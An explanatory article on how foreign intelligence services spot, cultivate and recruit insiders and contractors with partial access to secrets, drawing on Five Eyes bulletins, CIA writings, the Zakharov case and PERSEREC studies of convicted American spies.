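# How foreign intelligence services recruit insiders and contractors with partial access to sensitive information

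## What it means to recruit someone with partial access

Intelligence services gather secrets partly through people. An officer, or someone working for one, finds a person with lawful access to information, wins that person over and directs what they supply. Besides senior people, services recruit junior staff, contractors, former officials and outside experts, who each see only part of some sensitive work.

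In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a contractor edits procurement documents for a defence ministry three days a week and looks for freelance work to fill the other two. A small consultancy she finds online pays her $400 for a report on trade in the Indo-Pacific, which she writes from newspapers and published statistics. The client likes it and offers $1,500 for a second report, but this time he wants to know which shipyard the ministry favours for its new patrol boats. Nobody has mentioned spying. She has never opened a secret file, but she knows the answer, which the ministry has not announced.

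The outline of that story comes from the FBI's *Safeguarding Our Secrets*. It is the American edition of a bulletin that the security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States released together on 3 June 2026, according to MI5's *Five Eyes Joint Bulletin* (2026). The agencies attribute the method to China's military intelligence services. Arab News' *Five Eyes security alliance warns of Chinese espionage threat* (2026) reports that Beijing has repeatedly rejected such claims as "pure fabrication and malicious slander".

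### The terms

A *handler* is the intelligence officer who finds, cultivates and directs a source, or someone who does this on an officer's behalf. The CIA's *Spy Speak Glossary* uses the word only for the case officer who manages an agent. The wider definition fits online recruitment better, because the Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets* describes proxies who identify and research targets for an intelligence service.

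An *agent* is a person who supplies information to a foreign service, knowingly or not, without being its employee. People often use the word for the intelligence officer instead. In *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, Burkett notes that the agency's wartime predecessor used "agent" for both its own officers and their recruits, but he uses it only for recruits.

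An *insider* is anyone, including a contractor, with authorised access to an organisation's information, systems, premises or people. The term no longer implies wrongdoing. Until 2023 NPSA, the British government's authority on personnel security, counted people as insiders only if they exploited their access or intended to. Its current definition requires only access or knowledge, whether present or past. It therefore covers former officials, who still remember what they learned in the job.

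*Partial access* is authorisation to see or use some sensitive material, systems or people, but not all of them. Nearly everyone in secret work has only partial access, because organisations deliberately compartmentalise information, limiting each piece to those who need it. People differ in how close they are to the sensitive part. Reagan's *Terms & Definitions of Interest for Counterintelligence Professionals* (2014), a glossary for American defence staff, separates direct from indirect access and first-hand from second-hand. An engineer who runs a test has first-hand access to the result, and a colleague who hears about it from the engineer has second-hand access. Academics, journalists and freelance writers are further removed, and the Five Eyes agencies list them as having "indirect or peripheral access" to government information. Some of them hold no authorisation themselves but know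 people who do.

A *cover company* is a consultancy, think tank or recruitment firm that hides who the client is. It may be a fictitious firm with a website and no office, or it may be a real business. *Safeguarding Academia*, an August 2025 bulletin from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), discusses expert networks, which are firms that introduce specialists to paying clients. Most of their work has nothing to do with espionage, but they routinely conceal the final client. In the 2023 fiscal year, some of them offered staff of American defence contractors paid consultations on subjects such as hypersonic missiles and fighter aircraft. An employee who confirms that the network exists still doesn't know who the client is.

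*Elicitation* means drawing out information in ordinary conversation without the other person noticing the purpose. The information may be about the work itself, or only about how much the person knows and whether they might be worth cultivating. The signs NCSC lists include a professional contact whose questions go beyond the contract, someone who wants to move the conversation off official channels, and an acquaintance who knows an unusual amount about the person's job.

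### From first notice to last meeting

Intelligence officers call their side of the process the *recruitment cycle*, a scheme that took shape in the Cold War. Burkett gives six stages: spotting a person who may have useful access; assessing what that person can reach and what might motivate them; developing the relationship; recruiting, when the person agrees to help; handling and training; and turning the agent over to another officer or ending contact. In the contractor's case, the recruiters spot her through the online search, do much of their assessing in the interview, and use the harmless report to develop the relationship and test whether she delivers.

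Online recruitment blurs the fourth stage. The classic scheme implies a moment when the recruiter asks and the target agrees. According to the Canadian guidance, however, recruiters may never reveal whom they work for, so that the target can plausibly deny having known. *Gradual escalation* replaces the proposition, with requests moving in small steps from public to non-public to restricted information. A person who plans to refuse an explicit proposition may therefore be recruited without realizing it.

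### Four kinds of source

A handler seeks out a recruited agent, whereas a *volunteer*, or walk-in, offers information unasked. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the US Defense Department, describes a volunteer with almost no formal access. Randy Jeffries was a messenger for a Washington firm that transcribed testimony for federal agencies and congressional committees. In 1985, two months into the job and without a security clearance, he set aside a stack of classified pages while destroying old papers, took them home and telephoned the Soviet Military Office. He later told undercover FBI agents that he had already handed over more than 40 pages, and asked them for $5,000. He pleaded guilty and received a sentence of three to nine years.

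Volunteers outnumber recruits in the American record. Of the 66 cases starting in 1990 or later whose beginnings Herbig could classify, 39 involved volunteers and 27 involved recruits. Foreign intelligence services recruited 16 of the 27, or roughly a quarter of all 66 cases, and the rest came in through friends or relatives. That share is little guide to how often services try to recruit people, because it covers only known offenders and leaves out anyone who turned an approach down.

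Nor, for the most part, do *unwitting sources*, who supply information without knowing that it goes to a foreign service. The contractor is one when she delivers her first report. Whether she still is after the second depends on what she has realized, or avoided realizing, about the client, and outsiders may never be able to tell. Although she answered the advertisement, she is not a volunteer, because the service placed it to attract people like her.

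The remaining kind of source is the service's own operative, placed inside an organisation under a false identity. NCSC says that Russia did this at Johns Hopkins University in Washington from 2018 to 2020, with an operative who posed as a Brazilian graduate student and could collect information on classmates, many of them bound for government jobs. US prosecutors have charged North Koreans with a remote version, in which IT workers take jobs at American firms under false identities. Teaching staff to recognise an approach does not stop an impostor, so employers have to check identity at hiring and afterwards. They still need the training, because identity checks do not protect a genuine employee whom somebody later befriends.

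### Why a service wants people who see only a part

The most obvious reason to recruit someone with partial access is that there are more such people. Compartmentalisation keeps the number of people who understand a whole programme small, and security staff tend to watch those few most closely. Many more people see only a budget line, a delivery schedule or a test rig. Contractors also make up a growing share of the offenders American authorities have caught. Among the offenders Herbig studied, 21 per cent of those since 1990 were government contractors, compared with 11 or 12 per cent in the earlier periods. Over the same span, the share who held no clearance while offending rose from 18 to 43 per cent.

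Neither figure shows that contractors or uncleared people are more likely to spy. Herbig attributes the rise in contractors to the hiring that followed the attacks of September 2001. Her percentages can't be converted into rates without knowing how many contractors were working in each period. The growth in uncleared offenders partly reflects which crimes prosecutors pursued, including export violations. A third of the uncleared people in her full sample worked with an accomplice who had classified access. Her data do show that people without clearances have still obtained something to pass on.

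Employers may also check such people less closely. NPSA says contractors typically have the same access as comparable employees, but some organisations apply lighter security requirements to them. Clients renew contracts repeatedly, so a contractor can stay for years with little or no re-screening. A contractor can also move to another department whose managers do not know what restrictions apply, and may get less welfare support than permanent colleagues, so that personal or financial problems go unnoticed. In the United States, federal regulation requires no background investigation for a contractor's employee who works 180 days or less in a calendar year, according to the Department of Veterans Affairs' Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), although the department itself requires a fingerprint check. The Department of Education OIG found that its department had not effectively implemented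 its own requirements for screening contractors.

Contractors are not always less closely scrutinised than officials. INSA's *Government Employees and Contractors Not Subject to Same Vetting Process* (2020) summarises a paper by the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, an American association, on people who hold security clearances. Homeland Security Today reports the paper's finding that individual contractors face more rigorous scrutiny than officials, because private companies can monitor their employees' social media and government agencies, though permitted to, did not. Scrutiny can vary this much because "contractor" covers both a cleared engineer at a large defence firm and a temporary worker on a five-month contract. A foreign service looking for the less guarded of the two would probably choose the temporary worker.

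People with partial access also know who has the rest of the information. A receptionist can name the project lead, and a staff recruiter running a training course knows who has just joined which team. The Canadian guidance lists interest in a person's network as a source of further recruits as one sign of a suspicious job posting. Ji Chaoqun's case shows how much a service may value this kind of help. According to NCSC, China's Ministry of State Security recruited him before he came to study in the United States, then had him collect information on American aerospace engineers whom it might approach. He did not need to understand aircraft engines to help identify these engineers. He was later imprisoned.

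Finally, facts that are harmless on their own can reveal something sensitive when combined, which is called *aggregation*. The Five Eyes agencies give this as the reason applicants with no direct access to classified information still matter, but they don't offer an example.

Suppose a company has a project nicknamed Heron. A temporary clerk in the personnel office complains to an acquaintance that nobody on Heron may take leave in the second week of March. A delivery driver tells someone else that the Heron crates are going to a disused harbour up the coast. A freelance translator tells a third person that she is working on the Heron manual, which is for an underwater microphone. Each detail is dull by itself, but together they suggest that the company will test a listening device at that harbour that week.

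Suppose an outsider starts with 52 possible weeks, 20 possible sites and 10 possible purposes, which makes 52 × 20 × 10 = 10,400 combinations. The clerk's remark alone leaves 200 of them, the driver's leaves 520 and the translator's leaves 1,040. All three together leave one. That combination is still an inference, since the crates might be going into storage, but it is narrow enough for a handler to check by asking a fourth person a single casual question.

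The facts could be connected only because each speaker used the same word when mentioning them, so a careful employer protects that link as well as the facts. Treating every fact as secret won't work, because staff will stop taking any of the rules seriously if lunch orders count as sensitive. None of the three could have seen the pattern from their own conversation, but a security office that heard about all three conversations might have.

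### Where the law draws the line

Most of the public cases are American, and American law has no single crime of spying. Herbig sorts prosecutions into five types, three of which bear most directly on someone a foreign service approaches. The classic type is passing defence information to a foreign government. The main statutes date from 1917 and do not mention classification, so the lack of a "secret" stamp is not in itself a defence. A person can also commit an offence without having any information to sell. A court martial sentenced Edward Buchanan, an Air Force student, to 30 months after he offered East German and Soviet officials classified documents that he did not have.

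A separate offence concerns a person's relationship with a foreign government more than the information they provide. Under the U.S. Code's *Agents of foreign governments*, anyone other than a diplomat or consular official who acts in the United States as a foreign government's agent without notifying the Attorney General as the law requires risks up to ten years in prison. The statute, as reproduced by OpenJurist, defines such an agent as an individual who "agrees to operate" subject to a foreign government's or official's direction or control. This is narrower than the intelligence sense of the word, because someone who doesn't know a government is involved has hardly agreed to its direction. It is also broader than many people expect, since the definition does not mention secrets. Herbig describes convictions of people who collected openly available information for foreign governments.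 A contractor who learns that her client is a foreign government and keeps writing reports for it could therefore still be prosecuted, even if she uses only newspapers.

The third offence, economic espionage, concerns trade secrets, including those of private companies. The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* (2021) prohibits stealing, copying or sending a trade secret without authorisation, and obtaining one by deception. The Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)* instructs jurors that prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted knowingly and intended or knew that a foreign government, instrumentality or agent would benefit.

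Each of these offences depends on something the accused person did or agreed to do. Receiving a message from a false recruiter is not an offence, and neither is reporting it. NCSC points out that federal rules require academic institutions cleared for classified work to report suspicious contacts. The Five Eyes agencies tell people who suspect an approach to start with their employer's security office.

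## 1942 to 1989: from wartime rules to the recruitment cycle

Officers of the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the wartime American service that preceded the CIA, learned little about recruiting agents before they went abroad. Burkett reviewed the service's training syllabuses and found that two of the 50 blocks of instruction at its advanced school covered recruitment. Officers did get a list of rules in a syllabus that the OSS director, William Donovan, approved in August 1942. Under these rules, an officer was to learn a person's interests, politics and weaknesses before approaching him, and tailor the appeal to him, for example by giving a priest religious reasons. The officer was to hint before asking, and leave himself a way out in case the person refused. The last rule, written in capital letters, was "DO NOT TRY TO BUY PEOPLE".

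The rule made sense in occupied countries, where many people already wanted the occupier gone. They could still be hard to recruit, because they could do nothing and hope that others would take the risks. Burkett suggests that recruiting them may have become easier as the war turned against the Axis and people wanted to show that they had not collaborated.

The OSS did pay agents, though, and seems to have had a preference about motives more than a ban on payment. Its *Secret Intelligence Field Manual* (1944) advises officers to prefer patriots where possible, and to let an agent regard money as a reward for his services, not the reason for them. Officers were to agree a rate at the outset with agents who worked for gain and keep to it, while watching for faked reports from anyone paid by results. They could also use minor officials and secret policemen in neutral countries who were friendly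 or "sufficiently rewarded".

New wartime agents began with simple tasks and moved on to harder ones as the officer came to trust them. The simple tasks tested their reliability rather than drawing them in gradually, since the agents generally knew that they were working against the enemy. Cold War officers, by contrast, gave small tasks to people who had not agreed to anything.

After the war, American recruiters mainly wanted officials of communist governments. These officials had access to state secrets but no foreign occupier to resist, so money was an obvious substitute for patriotism as a motive. Burkett cites a 2008 study by Herbig of Americans who had spied against their own country. Of those active in the first 32 years after 1947, 47 per cent claimed to have done it for money, as did 74 per cent of those exposed in the 1980s. These findings fit what case officers had come to believe,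 but the study came too late to have caused the shift from patriotism to money, and Americans explaining themselves after capture may not resemble the Soviet officials whom the CIA hoped to recruit.

Soviet recruiters seem to have moved in the same direction. According to Charney and Irvin's *The Psychology of Espionage* (2016), ideology was already losing its appeal before the Cold War ended, so the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, had to look for other motives. In the Soviet training text on which The Interpreter's *Notes on Recruitment of Agents' Networks* is based, the ideal prospect is a foreign-ministry official who can see coded telegrams and hates capitalism, but someone whose debts the service could settle would also do.

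### Money, ideology, compromise, ego

By the end of the Cold War, recruiters had a mnemonic for these motives, MICE, which stands for money, ideology, compromise (or coercion) and ego. It appears to have been first published in *On the Wrong Side* (1988), the memoir of Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. Charney and Irvin think the idea was probably popular before that. Petkus (2010), in *Ethics of Human Intelligence Operations*, considers the origin uncertain and cites a dictionary of intelligence terms that calls MICE a KGB acronym.

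Pyotr Popov, a lieutenant colonel in Soviet military intelligence, sold secrets to the Americans in the 1950s to support a wife and a mistress. Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for more than 16 years out of conviction and took no salary. Compromise covers blackmail, including the sexual traps for which Soviet services were notorious. Burkett says CIA training discourages coercion, however. An agent who resents his handler does just enough to avoid punishment, and may turn on him. Levchenko used "ego" to mean the wish for challenge and adventure, and later writers added wounded pride and grudges against an employer.

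It can be hard to assign a real person to one MICE category. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for Britain and the United States from 1961 to 1963, called himself a soldier for freedom. But his career had stalled because his father had been an officer in the White Russian army, and Petkus points out that Penkovsky asked his handlers for an American general's commission and a photograph of himself in the uniform. His motive could be classed as ideology or ego. Charney and Irvin object that the categories were not based on research and are so broad that an analyst can make almost any behaviour fit one. They also think MICE has limited value in predicting who will spy, which is unsurprising, since many people with debts or grudges never sell a document.

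A list of motives also leaves out the handler's influence. In 1985 Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who feared bankruptcy, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington to make a single sale for $50,000. Money explains the visit, but not why he went on to name nearly all the CIA's agents in the Soviet Union after the KGB had paid him. In a memoir that Burkett quotes, the KGB officer Victor Cherkashin recalls telling Ames that his safety was the KGB's only concern, and that it could not protect him without knowing who could expose him. Ames then took out a notepad and wrote down the names. Cherkashin is not a neutral witness to his own skill, but if his account is even roughly right, Ames gave up far more in that conversation than he had come to sell. Burkett's own list, RASCLS, consists of means of influence instead of motives.

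### The cycle from the target's side

The stages of the recruitment cycle are named for what the officer does, but *Concerning Espionage and Social Courtesy* (CIA, 1966) describes recruitment from the target's side. It was written to warn officials about adversary intelligence officers who worked under diplomatic cover. Because it is a composite account without named cases, it is better evidence of what security staff expected than of how often recruitment happened this way.

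Targets rarely notice that they are being spotted. At a reception, for example, a friendly foreign diplomat asks an official what he does and explains his own job. They may even have met by accident. The diplomat wants to know whether the official's work brings him near anything useful. If it does, the diplomat suggests lunch and asks for nothing else.

Assessment and development happen at the same time, and to the official they feel like the start of a friendship. The diplomat buys good meals and provides tickets for the ballet. He asks how the children are doing at school, whether money is tight, and what the official thinks of the international situation. These are ordinary questions between friends, but he also learns from the answers about possible motives or weaknesses. If the official turns down an invitation, more tickets may arrive by post, followed by a friendly telephone call or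 a visit to his home. The CIA thought most people gave way at least partly, out of courtesy.

American officers did much the same. According to Burkett, they would help a prospect with a visa or advise on a minor problem, because a favour creates a sense of obligation and gives the officer a reason to call again. They might also hint that they could hire well-paid consultants.

The diplomat then makes a first request, for something harmless that the official knows well. According to the CIA, this request is mainly a test of his reaction. A small gift follows, perhaps something for the official's wife. Public material suits this stage because the official can hand it over without breaking any obvious rule, so he has little reason to refuse and not much to report. If he refuses, the diplomat has revealed very little and can still seem merely curious. If he agrees, information and gifts become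 part of the friendship, and the next request will seem only slightly different.

Public material could also be valuable in itself. In 1988, the FBI director told senators that 21 scientific and technical libraries around New York were key targets of Soviet intelligence, according to *At the U.N. Library*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank.

In the CIA account, the handler recruits the official without openly proposing it. He steers the conversation towards the official's duties and eventually asks about documents the official can reach. He also offers information that would help the official in his own work, so the arrangement looks like an exchange between colleagues. Burkett gives the internal telephone directory as the classic first non-public item. Handing it over may do little damage, but the official has now supplied something he should not have,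 and the handler can present the next request as more of the same. Burkett adds that the handler need not be preparing to blackmail him, because people want to act consistently with what they have already done.

Once handling begins, the official may notice that his friend is behaving differently. The friend asks him not to telephone, moves some of their meetings to parks and subway stations, and pays him for documents. The friend, now his handler, may then pass him to a colleague. The colleague has no friendship to preserve, so he can tell the official bluntly what he has got into and resort to blackmail if necessary, even if the relationship began without any threat.

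The CIA called this the point of no return, but wrote a few paragraphs later that in a sense it is never too late to stop. It advised people with access to classified documents to tell their superiors about any contact with foreigners. This demands a lot of officials, but unlike waiting for a suspicious request, it means they report the contact before they have anything to be embarrassed about.

### Gennadi Zakharov and Leakh Bhoge

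Gennadi Zakharov, a Soviet physicist, came to New York in December 1982 to work for the United Nations on science and technology for development. American prosecutors later described him as a KGB agent. *Zakharov Indicted in N.Y. On Charges of Espionage* (Pincus, 1986) gives the fullest chronology of what he did next, drawing on the FBI's account. In April 1983 Zakharov approached a third-year computer science student at Queens College. He said he worked for the UN and was researching robotics and computer technology, and he offered to pay for research information.

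The student went to the FBI immediately, according to the bureau's affidavit, as summarised in *Daniloff Affair* (Wines and Ostrow, 1986). The FBI gave him the code name Birg. *New York* magazine revealed his real name, Leakh Bhoge, in 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). Because he reported the approach at the start, the record of the next three years shows how Zakharov treated someone he thought he was recruiting, but reveals little about how a real recruit would have responded.

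At a meeting on 3 May 1983, Zakharov said that he was a Soviet citizen and gave Bhoge money, although Bhoge had not yet delivered anything. From then until Bhoge graduated in January 1985, Zakharov paid him for microfiches of computer data from libraries and information centres. None of the data was classified, but the FBI said that Bhoge had stolen the microfiches.

As a student, Bhoge had no secrets to give, so Zakharov paid to have his résumé prepared and encouraged him to find a job at a high-technology company. In March 1985, before Bhoge had found a job, Zakharov began teaching him how to hold clandestine meetings and deliver material. The FBI, which had already been following Zakharov, now fitted Bhoge with a recording device. In September, Bhoge joined a company in Queens that made unclassified precision components for military aircraft engines and radars.

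Pincus reports that Zakharov then dropped his requests for computer data and asked for material about the company's work. On 18 January 1986, according to the affidavit in Wines and Ostrow, he told Bhoge to photocopy the first few pages of the operating manuals for its machines. On 10 May, about 37 months after their first conversation, the two men made a written agreement on a subway platform. Bhoge would obtain classified information for ten years, and Zakharov would pay according to its quantity and quality.

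They met again on 2 August, and then on 23 August at a subway station in Queens. Bhoge brought an envelope of low-classification documents about military jet engines, which the FBI had chosen for him to hand over. Zakharov gave him $1,000, and FBI agents arrested Zakharov on the platform. Pincus counts three documents in the envelope, but the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet U.N. Employee Indicted on Spy Charges* (1986) reports that the indictment mentions two.

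*Behind Spy Arrest of Russian* (New York Times, 1986) reports that some American officials said the arrest came when it did because they had decided to confront Moscow over its use of the United Nations for spying. Zakharov had no diplomatic immunity. Wines and Ostrow report that the FBI also feared losing its chance to arrest him, because Soviet officers commonly passed a source to a more senior handler with immunity once the source had broken the law. A grand jury indicted Zakharov on three counts: conspiracy to commit espionage, trying to buy classified military information, and attempting to send it to the Soviet Union.

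A Soviet diplomat said that the Americans had entrapped Zakharov. A week after the arrest, the KGB seized Nicholas Daniloff, an American journalist in Moscow, and the case became a dispute between the two governments. On 30 September Zakharov pleaded no contest to three espionage charges, accepting conviction without admitting guilt, and had to leave the United States. Because there was no trial, neither the entrapment claim nor the FBI's version of events was tested in court. *New York* magazine reported that the FBI had paid Bhoge $20,000. The bureau declined to comment, and the Los Angeles Times reported that Bhoge could not be reached.

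### Does cultivation exploit the agent?

Zakharov misunderstood his relationship with Bhoge, who knew what was going on. Usually the target is the one who misunderstands, and much of the ethical objection to cultivation follows from that.

Petkus objects to every stage of the cycle. An officer who spots a prospect is already treating a person as a means to someone else's end. Assessment intrudes on the prospect's privacy to look for weaknesses, and it can put him in danger if his own government notices the interest. Development relies on a friendship the officer is faking, which Petkus compares to seduction. The officer must then keep up the pretence while the agent risks prison or death. Burkett wants officers to become better at recruiting. A prospect, Burkett writes, should come to believe, "hopefully with good reason", that the officer is one of the few people who understand him, though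 the method works just as well when the belief is unfounded.

One defence is that secret intelligence protects many people and harms few. That may be true of a particular operation, but Petkus notes that the same reasoning can justify abandoning an agent as soon as that serves the greater number.

Another defence treats the relationship as a fair exchange. Petkus takes the idea from a novel by Gene Coyle, *The Dream Merchant of Lisbon*, in which a case officer works out what a person most wants, such as a new life in the West or security for his children, and offers it in return for secrets. The defence is more persuasive in the case of Penkovsky, who approached Western services himself and knew whom he was dealing with. It doesn't cover an official who thinks he is having lunch with a friend, because he has not agreed to any exchange. It fails more badly in a false-flag recruitment, where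 the agent believes he is helping one country but is helping another. His information may be used against the people he meant to help.

Services also say that they look after their agents. The OSS told its officers to give agents in trouble, and their families, every possible help "within the bounds of security". But officers who had to drop an agent were to put the organisation's welfare first and be ruthless if necessary. After Penkovsky's capture, a CIA memorandum of May 1963 argued that the agency needed to show concern for him, because future agents might stay away if it seemed to abandon its people. Petkus observes that this argument rested more on practical need than on any moral debt to Penkovsky.

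An agent whose service breaks its promises has little recourse. Elyesa Bazna, valet to the British ambassador in Ankara during the Second World War, sold British secrets to Germany under the code name Cicero. His German handler later wrote that the money had given him a certain power over Bazna. Much of the money turned out to be counterfeit British banknotes, and the post-war German government refused to compensate him.

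## 1985 to 2017: what studies of convicted spies found

In 1985 American authorities arrested eleven Americans for espionage, a record. The best known, John Walker, had worked as a Navy cryptographic radioman and had been spying for 20 years. Jonathan Pollard, a naval intelligence analyst, had carried boxes of classified documents out of his office for an Israeli handler to copy. A commission under General Richard Stilwell examined what had gone wrong and found little research to consult. On its recommendation, the Defense Department founded what is now the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) in 1986.

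PERSEREC collected and counted espionage cases, and much of the statistical information security staff have about American spies comes from that work. A separate group of government researchers had been interviewing convicted spies since 1983, two years before the 1985 arrests, in an interagency effort called Project Slammer. Those interviews show how hard it is to learn anything reliable by asking the spies themselves.

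### How PERSEREC counted spies

Wood and Wiskoff published the centre's first results in *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (1992). They searched newspapers, biographies and earlier collections of cases, found more than 150 possible spies, and kept the 117 who public sources showed had spied or tried to. For each person they recorded details such as age, job, clearance, payment, apparent motive and how the spying began. They used only public sources so that they could publish the results widely. Later reports, in 2002, 2008 and 2017, extended the count to 150, 173 and 209 people.

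Most of these people were convicted, but the database also includes some who defected, killed themselves before trial or received immunity. The criteria for inclusion have also changed. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) removed the atomic spies of the 1940s to concentrate on the Cold War. By 2017 the database also included people who had leaked secrets to the press or exported restricted technology. Differences between reports may therefore be due to these changes as much as to changes in the kind of people who spied.

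### Volunteers and recruits

The 2017 report groups people by when they began spying. The figures below are Herbig's, with the percentages recalculated to include only people whose route into spying is known.

| Began spying | Volunteered | Recruited by family or friends | Recruited by a foreign service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 34 (51%) | 7 (10%) | 26 (39%) |
| 1980–1989 | 47 (64%) | 12 (16%) | 15 (20%) |
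| 1990–2015 | 39 (59%) | 11 (17%) | 16 (24%) |

In every period, only a minority of known American spies were recruited by a handler who picked them out as strangers and spent months cultivating them. The 1992 report had already found a similar pattern, with 73 volunteers, 17 people recruited by family or friends and 26 recruited by a foreign service. If these proportions hold for all spies, an employer that trains staff only to recognise a stranger cultivating them has prepared them for the less common route into spying. It should worry at least as much about an employee with debts or a grievance who telephones an embassy.

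But the proportions probably don't hold for all spies, because volunteers are easier to catch. A volunteer has to contact people he doesn't know, often at an embassy whose entrance and telephones the FBI may be monitoring. A spy recruited by a foreign service already has a contact, who usually knows how to avoid attention.

In the 1992 figures, authorities stopped 35 of the 117 people at their first attempt, before they had passed anything on. According to Wood and Wiskoff, 91 per cent of those 35, or 32 people, were volunteers. That leaves 41 volunteers who did pass information, compared with 40 of the 43 recruits, so volunteers and recruits were almost equal in number among spies who delivered something. Herbig and Wiskoff found a similar pattern ten years later. All but one of the people recruited by a foreign service had passed information.

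Nobody knows how many volunteers or recruits were never caught. If equal numbers volunteered and were recruited, and the authorities caught six in ten volunteers but only two in ten recruits, three-quarters of the known cases would be volunteers. The real catch rates might be closer together, since some volunteers were hard to find. Robert Hanssen of the FBI, for example, mailed an offer to a Soviet official's home in 1985 and passed secrets, with interruptions, for 15 years.

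Some people are also hard to categorize. Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, met Tai Shen Kuo at a party in 2006. Kuo, a Louisiana businessman born in Taiwan, was working for a contact in the Chinese government, but he told Bergersen that the information would go to Taiwan. He took Bergersen to restaurants, paid for trips to Las Vegas and offered the prospect of a partnership in a consulting firm. He first asked for open-source reports from Bergersen's office, then for restricted and classified ones. Both men later pleaded guilty to conspiracy charges. A friend recruited Bergersen, but a foreign government was directing the friend, so a coder could reasonably put Bergersen in either category.

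The FBI approached Robert Hoffman, a retired Navy submarine specialist, with a letter that seemed to come from a Russian. He agreed within hours to help. A court convicted him of attempted espionage and sentenced him to 30 years. Because the FBI made the first contact, the case doesn't show whether he would ever have approached the Russians himself.

A handler can also influence someone who volunteered, as Cherkashin's talk with Ames suggests. In March 2000 Hanssen left his Russian handlers a letter complaining that they had not answered him. "I hate silence," he wrote, and asked them at least to say goodbye. Herbig quotes a CIA study which found that spies often form an intense, emotional bond with their handlers, and that good handlers use it to keep them steady.

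Herbig and Wiskoff recorded which spies had foreign attachments, meaning relatives, close friends or regular business contacts abroad or among non-citizens. Foreign services had recruited two-fifths of the spies with such ties and 6 per cent of those without. Services may choose people with ties because they are easier to reach, or American investigators may watch such people more closely. The figures leave out everyone who refused, so they do not show that people with ties are more likely to agree.

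### People with no clearance

The most useful figures on partial access cover 62 people who had no security clearance when they began spying. Herbig groups them by how they obtained something to pass on.

| Source of the information | People |
|---|---|
| An accomplice with current access to classified information | 21 |
| Unclassified information | 16 |
| Their own memory of classified information | 10 |
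| Theft of classified information | 5 |
| Restricted but unclassified information | 5 |
| None: they falsely claimed to have access | 2 |
| Classified documents kept after they lost access | 2 |
| An accomplice's memory of classified information | 1 |

More than a third, 22 people, depended on somebody else for access to information. Gwendolyn Myers worked in a bookshop and as an administrative assistant in a bank, jobs that would have given a security office no reason to notice her. Her husband, a State Department analyst, memorised material or brought home notes, and she typed them up for Cuba. They spied together for 30 years.

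Another 12 used what they remembered or had kept from earlier work. One of them, Hoffman, wrote out secret naval information from memory after he retired, so there was no missing document to trace. Jeffrey Charlton, an engineer who left Lockheed in 1989 unhappy with his retirement terms, took classified papers on anti-submarine programmes with him. He later offered them for $100,000 to an undercover FBI agent.

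Old information can keep its value for a long time. Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer, went to prison in 1997 for selling secrets to Russia. In 2006 he began using his son Nathaniel, who had never worked for the agency, to carry messages from prison to the Russians. The Russians wanted to know how Nicholson thought he had been caught, hoping to learn who had betrayed him. They paid Nathaniel $47,000 for his father's recollections, which were about ten years old. Both men pleaded guilty.

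A further 21 passed unclassified information, although in five cases it was restricted in some other way. John Yai, a Los Angeles businessman, sent North Korea publicly available material about American policy. He also tried to place young Koreans in jobs with access to secrets. His handlers paid him at least $18,000. He pleaded guilty to acting as a foreign agent and to customs offences, and received two years in prison.

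The latest group includes a truck driver, a pizza parlour clerk, an airline gate agent and a taekwondo instructor, so a person doesn't need an obviously sensitive job to become involved in spying. PERSEREC recorded clearances but not how much of a programme each person knew about, so its figures don't show how many of the cleared spies had only partial access.

The rise in the contractors' share since 1990 also needs careful interpretation, because Herbig's three periods together contain only 30 contractors, 14 of them in the last. In 2002, Herbig and Wiskoff had counted 35 contractors in a smaller version of the same database, so some of those people were evidently classified differently by 2017. With groups this small, reclassifying four or five people would noticeably change the trend.

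### What they were paid and why they did it

Spying seems to pay badly, and Herbig calls it "a loser's game". Among people who began spying in 1990 or later and whose payments are known, 34 of 50, or 68 per cent, received nothing. The share was 35 per cent before 1980 and 60 per cent during the 1980s.

Much of this reflects how many people were caught early. Over the whole period, 94 people received no money, and the authorities stopped 46 of them before they could deliver anything. Another 24 acted for a cause or another country and did not ask to be paid. Those who were paid often received substantial sums, and 12 of the 16 paid since 1990 received at least $10,000. The 68 per cent is therefore no reassurance to someone who is being offered money for a report. Recruiters have good reason to pay at first, because early payments make the arrangement feel like ordinary work.

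PERSEREC's coders also judged each person's motives, using categories that overlap with MICE. Money played some part for 60 per cent of those who began spying before 1980, 78 per cent of those who began in the 1980s, and 55 per cent of the latest group (37 of 67 people). It has therefore become less dominant since the 1980s. Herbig writes in the summary that money was a motive for 28 per cent of the latest group, but that figure is money's share of the 134 motives that the coders assigned to the 67 people.

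Divided loyalties, meaning a commitment to another country or cause, motivated about a quarter of people in the two earlier groups and 45 per cent in the latest. Part of that increase comes from the wider definition of espionage. Coercion became less common. It played some part for seven people who began before 1980 and for two in each later group, and it has not been anyone's main motive since 1980. Herbig attributes the decline partly to the fall of the communist governments in Eastern Europe, which could no longer threaten people's relatives, and partly to the growing acceptance of homosexuality, which had been a common subject of blackmail.

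Ingratiation, the wish to please somebody or win their favour, is the motive that best fits gradual recruitment. It played a part for six people in the first group, 12 in the second and 22 in the latest, a third of that group. Bergersen's friendship with Kuo is one example. But the category also includes people who helped a husband, a lover or a father, so the increase can't be attributed to professional handlers alone.

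### Asking the spies

Project Slammer looked beyond such categories to spies' personalities and circumstances. Between 1983 and 1998, its researchers interviewed convicted spies, often in prison, and some of their friends, relatives and colleagues. They worked from a long list of questions and gave many of the spies psychological tests.

The project did not produce the reliable findings its designers wanted. According to Herbig and Wiskoff, the questions, the number of questions and the conditions varied from one interview to the next, and interviewers lacked precise definitions of what they were trying to measure. The government suspended the work. Better interviewing would have solved only part of the problem, because there are few convicted spies to interview. Interviewing only spies also can't show how they differ from colleagues who had the same access and troubles but never spied. That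 would take a comparison group, and Herbig and Wiskoff mention none.

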